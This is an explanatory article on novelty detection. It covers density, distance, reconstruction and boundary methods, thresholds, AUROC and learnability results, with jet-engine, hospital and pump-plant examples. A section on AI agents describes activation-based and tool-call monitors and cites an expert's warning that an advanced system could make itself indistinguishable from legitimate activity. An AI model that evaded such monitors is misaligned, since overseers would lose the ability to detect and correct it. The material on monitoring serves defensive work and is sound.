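# Novelty detection: how automated systems flag unfamiliar events and choose which ones a human operator sees

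## What novelty detection does in an automated system

Novelty detection lets an automated system pick out events unlike the data its designers had when they built it. The system holds a statistical description of normal operation, called the model of normality. It gives each new event a novelty score, which rises as the event departs further from that model, and flags the event when the score passes a threshold. A human operator may then look at the event and decide what to do.

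Automated systems need novelty detection because some events are ones nobody foresaw. Designers usually automate recognition by training a classifier, a program that learns to sort inputs into categories from many labelled examples of each. A classifier trained on healthy machines and two kinds of fault has only three categories, so it will put any other kind of fault into one of them. Designers cannot always collect the missing examples. Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Review for One-class Classification*, point out that some events are too rare or too dangerous to collect, and that others do not exist yet.

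### Learning from normal data only

Pimentel, Clifton and colleagues (2014) explain in *A review of novelty detection* that critical systems produce enough normal data to model normality accurately, but usually too little abnormal data to model each way of failing explicitly. The designer therefore models normal behaviour and treats departures from it as suspect. Engineers at Oxford developed this argument on jet engines and hospital patients, which have little in common physically.

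Before Rolls-Royce delivers an engine, test staff run it slowly from idle to full speed and back while gauges on the casing record its vibration. In *Support Vector Novelty Detection Applied to Jet Engine Vibration Spectra*, Hayton, Tarassenko and colleagues wanted to catch engines whose vibration had an unusual shape across the speed range. They often had only one recorded example of a given abnormality, and the test also had to catch abnormalities that no earlier engine had shown. A larger archive would ease the shortage of examples, but it still would not include faults that had never occurred.

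Differences between individuals make a catalogue of failures even harder to compile. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2013) observe in *Extending the Generalised Pareto Distribution for Novelty Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* that jet engines of the same class can run "rough" or "smooth", and that human physiology varies with age, demographic background and genes. Abnormal data can also be very scarce. The paper uses data from a clinical trial at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Centre, which recorded over 18,000 hours of vital signs from 332 high-risk patients. Clinical experts judged about 43 of those hours, from 44 patients, to show an abnormal condition. Patients with no abnormal event contributed about 16,000 hours, roughly 370 times the abnormal total.

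Variation between engines also complicates the model of normality, because a model broad enough to accept every healthy engine may accept a normally smooth engine that has begun to run rough. *Inter-engine variation analysis for health monitoring of aerospace* describes one remedy, a method that uses healthy data to model the expected difference between two engines and then looks for departures from it.

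Labelled data is also expensive to collect. *Anomaly Detection Based on Indicators Aggregation* (2014) reports that experts have to label abnormal aircraft engine data by hand, and that current engines are so reliable that there is very little of it to label. The paper evaluates its method on artificial data to justify the expense of collecting a large labelled set.

Hayton and colleagues concede that an ordinary two-class classifier is "certainly preferable" to a model trained only on normal data when the available abnormal examples are representative of those the system will meet later. The case for novelty detection therefore depends on whether future failures will resemble the known ones, which is hard to check in advance.

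Designers can also use the few failures they have. In a second analysis, Hayton and colleagues used the average of the known abnormal engines as a rough guide to where abnormality lies. This separated normal from abnormal engines better, though the gain was smaller for normal engines held back from training. *Learning a Normal World Model for Few-Shot Boundary-Calibrated Abnormality Detection* (2026) first trains a model on normal operation, then uses a few abnormal examples only to adjust the threshold around it. One or two examples can help set how cautious the threshold should be, though they could not realistically teach a model every possible fault.

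### A plant with 100 pumps

As an example, take an invented plant with 100 pumps. Every minute, sensors on each pump send a reading of two numbers, the pump's temperature and the strength of its vibration. The plant produces 144,000 readings a day. Its operators work in shifts, with exactly one on duty at all times.

The readings arrive at 100 a minute, so the operator has only 0.6 seconds for each and cannot inspect them one by one. The plant has long records of normal operation but few records of failure, and its engineers do not claim to know every way a pump can fail.

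### From normal data to a referral

Engineers begin by collecting normal data, which requires deciding what counts as normal. Hospital researchers have defined it in several ways. Clifton and colleagues studied a model built from about 3,500 hours of vital signs from 150 patients whom clinicians regarded as stable. Pimentel, Clifton and colleagues (2013), in *Modelling physiological deterioration in post-operative patient vital-sign data*, used data from surgical patients who had recovered normally, and tested the model on patients who deteriorated badly enough to return to intensive care. *Trajectories of vital signs in patients with COVID-19* takes its normal readings from the point of hospital discharge.

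Every later score depends on these choices. A reading typical of a patient who is fit to go home may be unusual for one who left the operating theatre that morning, and the 2013 surgical study found that the vital signs of normally recovering patients changed during their stay. At the pump plant, the engineers have to decide whether the normal data should include start-up, cleaning and hot weather. If they leave out start-up, the system may flag every start-up.

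Next the engineers fit a model of normality to the data. In many systems the model is a probability distribution, which describes how likely different readings are. Temperature and vibration vary continuously, so the chance of any exact reading is practically zero. These systems therefore use the density, which measures how concentrated normal readings are around a given point. On a map with temperature along one side and vibration along the other, the density would be the height of the ground, with hills where normal readings are common and plains where they are scarce. Other methods draw a boundary around the normal readings without estimating the density.

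A probability density over several measurements at once can reveal unusual combinations that separate limits would miss. Clifton and colleagues give the example of a patient who breathes slightly faster than usual while their blood oxygen falls slightly. An alarm on either measurement alone might not sound. Together, the two changes are very improbable in a stable patient and typically indicate failing respiratory function, since breathing often speeds up to counteract falling oxygen.

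For each new event the system then computes a novelty score. If x stands for the event's measurements and f(x) for the density of the model at that point, a common score is

z(x) = −log f(x)

The logarithm turns very small densities into manageable numbers, and the minus sign makes the score rise as the density falls. With the natural logarithm, a reading with a tenth of another's density scores about 2.3 points higher. The hospital model calculates its score this way from four measurements: heart rate, respiratory rate, blood oxygen and systolic blood pressure.

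The system raises a flag if the score z(x) is greater than a threshold k. Setting k means weighing missed events against false alarms, and the designers of the hospital model chose theirs to reduce errors on normal and abnormal data that was new to the model. For aircraft engines, according to *Anomaly Detection Based on Indicators Aggregation*, a missed early sign can lead to a flight turning back or being cancelled, while a false alarm can lead staff to inspect or even remove a healthy engine.

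A flag can lead to three outcomes:

- The system records the flag and nobody acts on it.
- The system acts automatically, for instance by stopping the pump.
- The system sends the flag to the operator for a decision. This is a referral.

Novelty detection needs a person to interpret its flags because a model built from normal data has no fault categories. A classifier trained on labelled faults can identify a worn bearing, for example, but a model of normality can only flag a reading as improbable and score how improbable it is. Somebody still has to find out whether the pump is failing, the sensor is faulty or the plant is running in a legitimate new way. In the hospital system, flags went to clinical staff as alerts. Hayton and colleagues gave Rolls-Royce's test engineers a list of engines ranked by novelty, so the engineers could see which engines were most unusual as well as which side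 of the boundary each one fell on.

### Measuring how well a detector works

At a given threshold, a detector has a detection rate, which is the share of important events that it flags, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of normal events that it flags. In the engine study, Hayton and colleagues trained their model on 99 normal engines and tested it on 40 other normal engines and 23 engines with at least one abnormal feature in their vibration. At one setting, the model flagged 11 of the 40 normal engines, a false alarm rate of 27.5%, and 21 of the 23 abnormal engines, a detection rate of about 91%.

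| | Engines | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal engines held back from training | 40 | 11 | 27.5% (false alarm rate) |
| Engines with an abnormal feature | 23 | 21 | 91.3% (detection rate) |

Because the samples are small, one engine more or less would change the false alarm rate by 2.5 percentage points and the detection rate by more than 4. The detection rate measures agreement with Rolls-Royce's experts, who had decided which engines were abnormal. The setting allowed at most a tenth of the training engines to fall outside the boundary, but more than a quarter of the other normal engines did. A boundary usually fits the data it was drawn around better than it fits new data, so designers measure false alarms on normal events that they kept out of training.

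With a higher threshold, the system raises fewer false alarms but misses more abnormal events. To compare scoring methods before choosing a threshold, researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate across all thresholds.

The area under that curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen novel event scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every novel event outscores every normal event. In the engine study, pairing each of the 23 abnormal engines with each of the 40 normal ones gives 920 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the abnormal engine scored higher in 828 of them. AUROC measures how well the scores rank events, but it does not give the number of false alarms an operator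 would face, because that depends on the threshold and on how many normal events pass through the system.

### Present uses and history

Airlines and engine makers analyse in-flight measurements on the ground to find early signs of engine trouble. Staff in general hospital wards may take vital signs as much as 12 hours apart, but wearable sensors now make continuous monitoring possible. *Quantifying physiological stability in the general ward using continuous vital signs monitoring* applies a density estimate to such data. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues tested their method in *Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Support Vector Machines* on both patients and an industrial combustion system. Security teams use related methods to look for intrusions in network traffic, and banks use them to look for fraud in transactions.

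The oldest method related to novelty detection is the statistical outlier test, which checks whether one measurement lies too far from the rest to belong with them. Training a classifier on a single category came later. Hayashi and colleagues trace the idea to a 1975 paper by Minter on "single-class classification" and find the term "one-class classifier" in a 1989 conference paper by Hush, who trained neural networks on one class. Moya and Hush developed the approach in the 1990s, but the computers of the time limited what neural networks could do. At a conference in 1999, Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues presented a way to draw a boundary around normal data without first estimating its density (*Support vector method for novelty detection*, 2000). Hayton and colleagues extended this method for jet engines. In the late 2010s, researchers began doing one-class classification with deep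 neural networks, which have many layers and learn their own features from raw data such as images.

Since 2016, a related line of research has studied neural networks that sort inputs into many categories and return an answer even for an input unlike anything in their training data. An input is called "out-of-distribution" if it is drawn from a different source or process than the training data. The earliest paper that Hayashi and colleagues found in the Scopus index under "out-of-distribution detection" dates from 2018. By April 2024, Scopus listed 1,888 articles under "novelty detection" and 37,253 under "anomaly detection". Researchers use these three terms for overlapping tasks and disagree about the boundaries between them.

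## What counts as a novel event

An event is novel if it differs from the data the designers had when they built the system. To apply this definition, someone must choose which record to compare the event with, which measurements describe it, and how large a difference counts. Two engineers who choose differently can disagree about whether the same event is novel without either being wrong.

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, put the definition in mathematical form. They suppose that normal events follow a probability distribution with density p⁺(x), and they define the set of anomalies as

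A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ}

The cutoff τ is a density so low that normal events seldom fall below it. It serves the same purpose as the threshold k on the novelty score. The formula is useful only if most normal events fall within a limited region, a condition Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. A bell curve satisfies this assumption because about 95% of its probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, even though the curve never reaches zero.

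Engineers rarely know p⁺ itself. They estimate it from a finite record, so an event in that record can still be improbable under the estimate.

### Neighbouring terms

Several other terms describe events that do not fit. They differ mainly in what the system compares and what it has to output.

| Term | Question | Example at the pump plant |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Which items in this data set are unlike the rest? | An engineer tidying last year's readings finds one of 900 degrees |
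| Anomaly | Does this event depart from a normal defined in advance? | A pump specified for 50 to 70 degrees reads 85 |
| Novelty | Does this event differ from the data the designers had? | A pump gives a mix of temperature and vibration absent from the record |
| Unknown class (open-set recognition) | Which known category does this belong to, if any? | A classifier of two fault types has to name those two and reject a third |
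| Out-of-distribution input | Does this come from a source other than the training data's? | Somebody wires a compressor to a pump's channel |
| Change in a process | Has the source of the events changed? | Average vibration creeps up for months while each reading stays in its usual range |

Pimentel and colleagues treat several of these terms as synonyms. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates five tasks. In this scheme, outlier detection has no training stage, because the analyst has all the data from the start. Open-set recognition has to classify familiar inputs and reject unfamiliar ones, while novelty detection only has to reject the unfamiliar ones. The paper also distinguishes novelty from anomaly by attitude, since people who look for anomalies expect errors or fraud, while people who look for novelties often want new material to learn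 from.

The schemes conflict on simple cases. Ruff and colleagues report a usage in which a system trained on cats would treat a dog as an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm as an outlier, and only a newly created breed of cat as a novelty. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, the dog is a novelty because it belongs to no training category. Ruff and colleagues then drop the distinctions because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. This is reasonable when choosing a scoring method, but a designer still needs to know whether the system must also identify which category a familiar event belongs to, and whether it will judge single events or a trend.

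### New kinds of thing and new appearances

An unfamiliar input may be a new kind of thing or a known kind that looks different. Researchers call the first case semantic shift and the second covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a classifier trained to recognize dogs from photographs taken on grass. A fox is a semantic shift, and a dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a covariate shift.

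If new temperature sensors at a pump plant read two degrees high, that would be a covariate shift, because the readings change but the pumps are as healthy as before. A seal that fails in a new way would be a semantic shift. Designers usually want a classifier to keep working under a covariate shift and to refuse inputs that show a semantic shift. Yang and colleagues note exceptions such as medical image classification, where designers may prefer the system to refuse any image that departs from its training data. Designers cannot leave this choice to a model of normality, because either kind of shift can raise the novelty score.

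The two surveys also define semantic shift differently. Yang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y), the mix of categories, which in turn changes P(X), the mix of inputs. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y|X), the chance of each category given the input, and allow P(X) to stay the same. For example, after the plant changes its lubricant, bearings might wear out at temperatures and vibrations that used to indicate health. If the overall mix of readings is unchanged, no detector that uses only readings can detect the shift.

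### Hard cases

Suppose the plant's normal data include one emergency restart during a thunderstorm. A second such restart is not novel by the definition, because the designers had an example. A density model will probably flag it anyway, because one reading among millions barely raises the density around it. Density methods measure rarity and use it as a stand-in for novelty. A designer who draws the boundary around 95% of normal events chooses to flag the other 5%.

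Familiar parts can also form a new combination, like the slightly fast breathing and slightly low blood oxygen in the hospital example. The system can detect the combination only if its description keeps the parts together. Ruff and colleagues extend the point to sequences, which they call collective anomalies. If a pump stops and restarts twelve times in an hour, each reading may be normal for a pump starting, running or stopping, so a detector that scores one reading at a time will miss the pattern. But with a longer description, almost every possible combination will be missing from the record. Twenty measurements, each sorted into ten bands, have 10²⁰ possible combinations, while the plant takes about 53 million readings a year. Designers therefore need a measure of similarity as well as a list of what has happened.

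Whether an event is novel can depend on its context, such as the time of day. Suppose half of all readings come from the day and half from the night, and pumps run above 70 degrees in 20% of day readings but only 0.02% of night readings. About one in ten of all readings is then above 70 degrees, so a hot pump at midnight looks unremarkable, even though only one in 5,000 night readings is that high. Ruff and colleagues handle such contextual anomalies with a conditional density, p⁺(x|t), where t is the context. To use it, the designer has to identify the relevant context and record it.

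Harmful events may look ordinary. *From Noise to Signal*, a 2026 paper on security logs, observes that many automated agents are designed to run quietly and steadily on a network, in patterns that resemble legitimate use, and gives this as a reason why methods that rely on sharp deviations fall short. Harmless events can also look suspicious because they are unusual. A healthcare security leader quoted in Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* described authorised users whose jobs involve logging in several times in three months, then returning after up to a year away.

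An event may still be novel on its tenth occurrence, because the definition refers to the data that designers had when they built the system. The previous nine occurrences don't count unless somebody adds them to the record, although an operator who has dealt with all nine is unlikely to call the tenth new. Adding a harmless cleaning cycle to the record saves work, but adding a leaking seal makes the system treat leaks as normal, which is one hazard of updating a model for drift.

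An event's novelty depends on how it compares with a record, whereas its importance depends on what people stand to lose or gain. Ruff and colleagues make the same point about anomalies in science, where one may be a worthless measurement error and another a cancer patient who has survived unusually long. The novelty score alone cannot separate these two cases.

### How the description changes the answer

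Even with a perfect model of normality, an event's score depends on the scale that engineers use to describe it. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) begin from the principle that a detector with unlimited data should flag the same events under any two descriptions that can be converted into each other without losing information. This principle seems hard to reject, but density-based methods violate it.

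Take a measurement x between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that high values are more common than low ones. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, which makes 0.1 look nine times less probable. Now record u = x² instead. If x were the speed of a vibration, u would be proportional to its energy, and either number would give the other. To convert a density, divide it by the rate at which the new scale changes with the old one:

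density of u = 2x ÷ 2x = 1

On the new scale the density is the same everywhere, so no value looks improbable. Squaring again, to w = x⁴, reverses the original ranking of values by density.

| Scale | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 | Which looks improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| u = x² | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| w = x⁴ | 50 | about 0.62 | 0.9 |

On every scale, 1% of events fall at or below x = 0.1, and another 1% fall between about x = 0.894 and x = 0.9. Probability alone gives no reason to regard one group as stranger than the other, so somebody has to decide which groups of events to consider.

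Le Lan and Dinh prove that the example is general. Under mild conditions, stretching a single coordinate can give every point any chosen positive density. With two or more measurements, a conversion can swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They also build an image in which nearly all pixels are close to black, a few are white, and fewer still are a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels, but the density method flags only the dark grey ones, because the black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much colour space as the white ones and so have the same density.

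Engineers often choose between millimetres per second and decibels for reasons unrelated to faults, though they rarely distort their scales on purpose. The argument applies directly only to continuous measurements, although Le Lan and Dinh point out that the choice of categories has a similar effect in discrete data. It also assumes that normal events have positive density everywhere, because no change of scale can move an event into the normal region if it lies where normal events never occur.

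Le Lan and Dinh suggest dividing the density of normal events by the density of an explicit background distribution, which represents what abnormal events might look like. This ratio is the same on every scale. If the background is uniform in x, the ratio at x = 0.1 is 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2. On the u scale, the normal density is 1 and the background density is 5, so the ratio is again 0.2. This requires an explicit guess about abnormal events, but ordinary density scoring makes such a guess too, since it amounts to assuming a uniform background on whatever scale the engineers used.

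Reducing an event to one number also loses information. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates and extends a 2021 theorem by Zhang and colleagues about this loss. At the plant, a hot pump with weak vibration and a cool pump with strong vibration may get the same score. A fault could produce only the hot readings, yet have the same distribution of scores as healthy pumps. The detector would then flag faulty and healthy pumps at the same rate, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

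### What a detector can learn from normal data alone

These difficulties raise the question of whether any algorithm, given enough normal data, could learn to detect every novel event. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) answers this using learning theory, which studies when a program can generalise from examples.

In the setting Fang and colleagues study, the algorithm trains only on examples from the normal distribution, then receives a mixture in which an unknown share π of inputs comes from another distribution it has never sampled. They call each pairing of a normal and a novel distribution a domain. Detection is learnable over a set of domains if a single algorithm works for all of them, meaning its expected error approaches the lowest error available to its family of rules as the training data grow. The theorems depend on this requirement that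 the algorithm succeed on every domain in the set.

If the set contains every possible domain, detection is not learnable for any family of rules that can label readings as either normal or novel. This is because normal and novel readings can overlap. Suppose normal readings are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and novel ones evenly from 1 to 3. Flagging readings above 2 raises no false alarms but misses half the novel readings, while flagging those above 1 catches every novel reading but also flags half the normal ones. If 10% of readings are novel, the first rule has an error rate of 5% and the second 45%. If 90% are novel, the error rates are reversed. The best rule therefore depends on π, the proportion of readings that are novel, and normal data contain no information about π or where the novel readings lie.

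Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result, for domains in which normal and novel inputs never overlap. It covers families of rules that can reject any given point, can accept infinitely many points, and have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. Ordinary neural networks usually have a finite VC dimension, a property that makes learning from labelled examples possible. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the result by showing that detection still fails with no limit on the family of rules and no advance bound on the amount of training data. Any finite record fits infinitely many domains, including some where novel events lie in the gaps between recorded normal ones.

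Detection becomes possible once the designer can exclude enough of these domains. Fang and colleagues identify several sufficient conditions:

- The number of possible inputs is finite, normal and novel inputs do not overlap, and the neural network is large enough.
- The set contains only finitely many normal distributions over a bounded range of inputs. For each one, a single rule must come close to the lowest error on normal inputs and on every novel distribution that could accompany it.
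- The densities stay within fixed bounds over a limited space, and a family of rules of limited complexity contains a perfect rule for each domain.

Any digital sensor meets the condition on finite inputs, because it has finitely many possible readings. But the theorem concerns a record that grows without limit, and there are more possible photographs than any actual record contains.

A gap between normal and novel events is easier to picture. Suppose the engineers know that every faulty reading lies more than a distance τ from every healthy one (τ was a density earlier). They can accept any reading within τ of a recorded healthy reading and flag the rest. This rule never misses a fault, and it raises fewer false alarms as the recorded readings cover more of the healthy region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that such a gap is enough for learning, and that the designer can determine in advance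 how much data is enough if the healthy region also has a bounded width. Without a gap, learning is still possible if the densities are smooth enough. The engineers still have to choose a scale for measuring distance, so the description matters here too.

The shape of the normal region can matter more than its apparent simplicity when a system learns from normal examples alone. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that see examples from only one side of a boundary. If healthy pumps fill a rectangle, with upper and lower limits on temperature and on vibration, a learner can take the smallest rectangle that contains all the recorded readings. A criterion from the 1980s, restated in the paper, implies that healthy examples are not enough if a straight line at an unknown angle separates healthy pumps from faulty ones. Either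 boundary is easy to learn with labelled examples from both sides.

The theorems concern average error, but Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also find impossibility results for the measures engineers usually use to judge detectors, such as AUROC. The theorems' worst cases may be uncommon in practice, however. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and test sets have helpful properties, such as a gap. Fang and colleagues conclude that different settings need different algorithms.

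On this view, a useful detector depends on an assumption about how novel events will differ from normal ones, and its designers should state that assumption. For example, they might assume that a failing pump will run hotter or shake harder than any healthy pump under the same load. Engineers can check this against known faults and the physics of pumps, but they cannot confirm it for faults nobody has seen. This argument is strongest for machinery and weaker for security, where an intruder may deliberately look for gaps in the record.

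### Normal behaviour for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task by choosing its own steps, such as searching files, running code or sending messages. Its tasks may change daily, so its past is a poor guide to what it should do today. Suppose an agent at the pump plant has spent a month summarising maintenance logs. Today a manager asks it to order spare parts, and it opens the supplier contracts. This action is new for the agent, ordinary for purchasing agents, and expected given the assignment. If the agent had opened the same contracts while summarising logs, the action would still be new for the agent and ordinary for purchasing agents, but it would be unexpected given the assignment.

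In the notation for contextual anomalies, p⁺(x|t), the assignment is the context t. A plant's records may cover thousands of midnights but contain no earlier example of a particular assignment. The designer therefore has to group assignments into broader types, and the grouping determines which actions will look unusual.

Security teams report mixed success with such baselines. Abnormal AI surveyed security professionals for its *2026 State of Behavioral Security Report*. According to Help Net Security, nearly half rated their organisations not at all effective at establishing and maintaining a baseline for AI agents, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective. Only about half had any baseline for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. Yet about 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities (the accounts that software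 uses) than from people. Abnormal AI sells security products and so has an interest in the results, which are self-assessments and measure confidence more than detection. Respondents named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as the main obstacles to wider use of baselines, which fits the theoretical problem.

Researchers have tried several kinds of records as a baseline for normal behavior. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses the inputs, outputs and order of an agent's calls to external tools. A security team can collect these at a network gateway without seeing the agent's instructions or internal reasoning, which operators often keep confidential. This makes the method practical, but the instructions the team can't see may explain an odd call.

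*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) looks inside the language model instead. Its record consists of activations, the network's internal numbers, taken just before each action in trusted runs that succeeded. For each new step the monitor computes

z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖ / √d

where h_t is the list of d activations at step t, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations in the trusted runs. The score is roughly the typical distance from normal in standard deviations. The whole run takes the score of its least normal step, so one strange decision cannot hide among many ordinary ones. Success is an imperfect standard of normality, however. An agent may complete its task by a route its owner would have forbidden, and it may fail at a new task while behaving properly.

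Designers must also decide what counts as one event. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) distinguishes anomalies within a single agent, such as faulty planning or memory, from anomalies between agents, such as failures of communication or trust. A monitor that scores each agent separately could miss an anomalous group if each member behaves normally on its own.

Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) regarded anomaly detection as the most practical way to catch AI threats that nobody has seen before, but one warned that a sufficiently advanced system could make itself indistinguishable from legitimate activity. According to the interviews, human-written signatures of known threats have also historically worked better in cybersecurity than automated anomaly flags. A team that monitors agents therefore has good reason to keep explicit rules about forbidden actions alongside any record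 of normal ones.

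## Scoring events against a record of normal operation

A system needs a rule for scoring how far an event lies from the record. Ruff and colleagues sort most of these rules into probabilistic models, one-class boundaries and reconstruction models, with purely distance-based methods as a separate group. Isolation forests, which split the data at random, came later than most of the classic rules. Engineers could run any of these methods on readings from the plant's two sensors, but the methods would score some readings differently because each is based on a different assumption about healthy pumps.

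### Density methods

The simplest density model is a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to several measurements. To fit one, engineers compute the mean and standard deviation of each measurement and the correlation between each pair of measurements. Suppose healthy pumps have a mean temperature of 60 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and a mean vibration of 3.0 millimetres per second with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation is 0.8, so hotter pumps usually vibrate more.

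Two new readings arrive, (63, 3.5) and (63, 2.5). Both are 1.5 standard deviations too hot. The first is one standard deviation above the mean vibration and the second is one below it, so separate limits on the two sensors would treat them alike. The squared Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Here a and b are the two deviations in standard deviations, and r is the correlation.

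- For (63, 3.5): D² = (2.25 − 2.4 + 1) ÷ 0.36 = 0.85 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 2.4
- For (63, 2.5): D² = (2.25 + 2.4 + 1) ÷ 0.36 = 5.65 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 15.7

For two Gaussian measurements, the share of healthy readings with a larger D² is e^(−D²/2). That share is about 31% for the first reading and about 0.04%, or one in 2,600, for the second, in which a hot pump is unusually still. The score −log f(x) equals D²/2 plus a constant (about 1.3 here), so it ranks readings in the same order as D².

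With more measurements, the formula becomes D² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), where μ is the list of means and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the measurements vary together. Engineers have to estimate every distinct entry in that table from the record, which means three entries for two measurements and 5,050 for 100.

A single Gaussian has only one peak, so it fits poorly when a plant has more than one normal way of running. Suppose half the pumps run slowly at about 50 degrees and half run fast at about 70, each group with a standard deviation of 2. A Gaussian fitted to all of them has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 10, so it rates 60 degrees as the most normal temperature, even though healthy pumps are almost never at 60.

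A Gaussian mixture solves this problem by adding several bell curves together:

f(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_mN(x; μ_m, Σ_m)

Each N is one bell curve and each w is its share of the readings. With one curve for each speed, the density at 60 degrees is about 134,000 times lower than at 50. The engineers have to choose m, the number of curves. Too few will merge separate groups, and too many may let a curve shrink around a handful of readings. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) tests an ensemble that reduces this risk. The ensemble fits several mixtures, discards the ones that poorly fit readings left out of their training samples, and averages the log densities from the rest.

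A kernel density estimate avoids choosing a number of groups. It places a small bump on each of the n recorded readings and averages them:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K_h(x − xᵢ)

The width h matters more than the shape of the bump. If h is too small, any reading that falls between recorded ones looks unfamiliar, and if h is too large, readings that no healthy pump produces look normal. The method also needs far more data as the number of measurements in each reading grows, because each bump covers a smaller share of the space.

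### Distance to recorded readings

Nearest-neighbour methods measure distance directly, without estimating a density. The score of a new reading is its distance to the k-th closest reading in the record. If the engineers set k to 5, a reading needs five recorded neighbours close by to count as ordinary. A single faulty reading in the record then cannot make a similar fault look normal, as it could with k = 1.

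Distance depends on units, so engineers usually divide each measurement by its standard deviation first. Otherwise, a difference of three degrees would count six times as much as a difference of 0.5 in vibration. After this scaling, the readings (63, 3.5) and (63, 2.5) are still equally far from the mean, but the first is much closer to its neighbours. In a record of 10,000 healthy readings that follow the Gaussian above, its fifth-nearest neighbour would typically be about 0.04 standard deviations away, compared with about 0.5 for the second reading. The distance to neighbours therefore reflects the correlation between temperature and vibration without anyone having to estimate it.

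Nearest-neighbour distance is closely related to kernel density. With Gaussian bumps, and leaving out constants,

−log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²) ≈ minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²

because the closest reading contributes most of the sum when h is small. A reading at a distance of 2h contributes 0.135, for example, and one at 4h only 0.0003. Ding and colleagues use this approximation to explain DTE, a detector from 2024 that its designers based on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps. One version of DTE turns out to rank readings exactly as the average squared distance to the k nearest neighbours does.

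Distance alone works badly when readings vary less in some normal conditions than in others. Pumps on standby might all stay within a fifth of a degree of each other, while working pumps spread over ten degrees. A standby pump that is one degree too warm may then be closer to its neighbours than many healthy working pumps are to theirs. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing the density of readings around a pump's reading with the density around its neighbours. A ratio near 1 is ordinary, and a high ratio means the readings are packed much more densely around the neighbours.

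Both methods require storing the record, or a sample of it, and searching it for every new reading. The plant's engineers would need to thin the record or build an index.

### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction methods compress each event and then try to restore it. They depend on normal events sharing a pattern simple enough to survive the compression and on abnormal events not fitting that pattern.

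Principal component analysis (PCA) does this with straight lines. It finds the directions along which the record varies most, keeps a few of them and drops the rest. The score is the squared distance between the event x and its restored version x̂:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

At the plant, the main direction is the one in which temperature and vibration rise together. With both readings measured in standard deviations, the variance is 1.8 along this direction and 0.2 across it. If the engineers keep only the main direction, the error is 0.5² ÷ 2 = 0.125 for (63, 3.5) and 2.5² ÷ 2 = 3.125 for (63, 2.5), which is 25 times as large.

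PCA can miss an extreme reading if the sensors keep their usual relationship to each other. For example, a pump at 70 degrees with a vibration of 5.5 is five standard deviations above the mean on both sensors. The reading lies exactly on the main direction, so its reconstruction error is zero, even though its squared Mahalanobis distance is about 27.8. Engineers can catch such cases by also scoring how far an event lies from the mean along the directions they kept.

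An autoencoder replaces the straight lines of PCA with neural networks. One network compresses the event into a short code, a second restores the event from the code, and training adjusts both to make the error small on normal data. This handles curved patterns and images, which PCA handles poorly, but makes it harder to check the assumption that abnormal events produce large errors. Training doesn't require them to, and if the code is too large, the networks may learn to copy any event, including abnormal ones.

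Engineers can also predict one measurement from the others and score the event by the prediction error. In the Gaussian example, a pump at 63 degrees should have a vibration of about 3.6, so the first reading is off by 0.1 and the second by 1.1. TabPFN-OD, a detector Ding and colleagues tested, averages such errors over many measurements to score an event.

### Boundaries around normal data

A boundary method only has to decide which side of a line each event falls on, which can take less data than estimating a density everywhere. The one-class support vector machine of Schölkopf and colleagues first maps each reading x to a point φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions. There it looks for a flat surface that separates most of the readings from the origin by as wide a margin as possible:

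minimise ½‖w‖² − b + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ, with w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ b − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The vector w sets the direction of the surface and b sets its offset. Each ξᵢ measures how far a training reading falls on the wrong side, and the novelty score is b − w·φ(x). The setting ν limits the share of training readings that may fall outside. With 10,000 readings and ν = 0.05, at most 500 lie outside the boundary, and at least 500 become support vectors, the readings that determine the boundary's position. The limit applies only to the training data, as the jet engine test showed.

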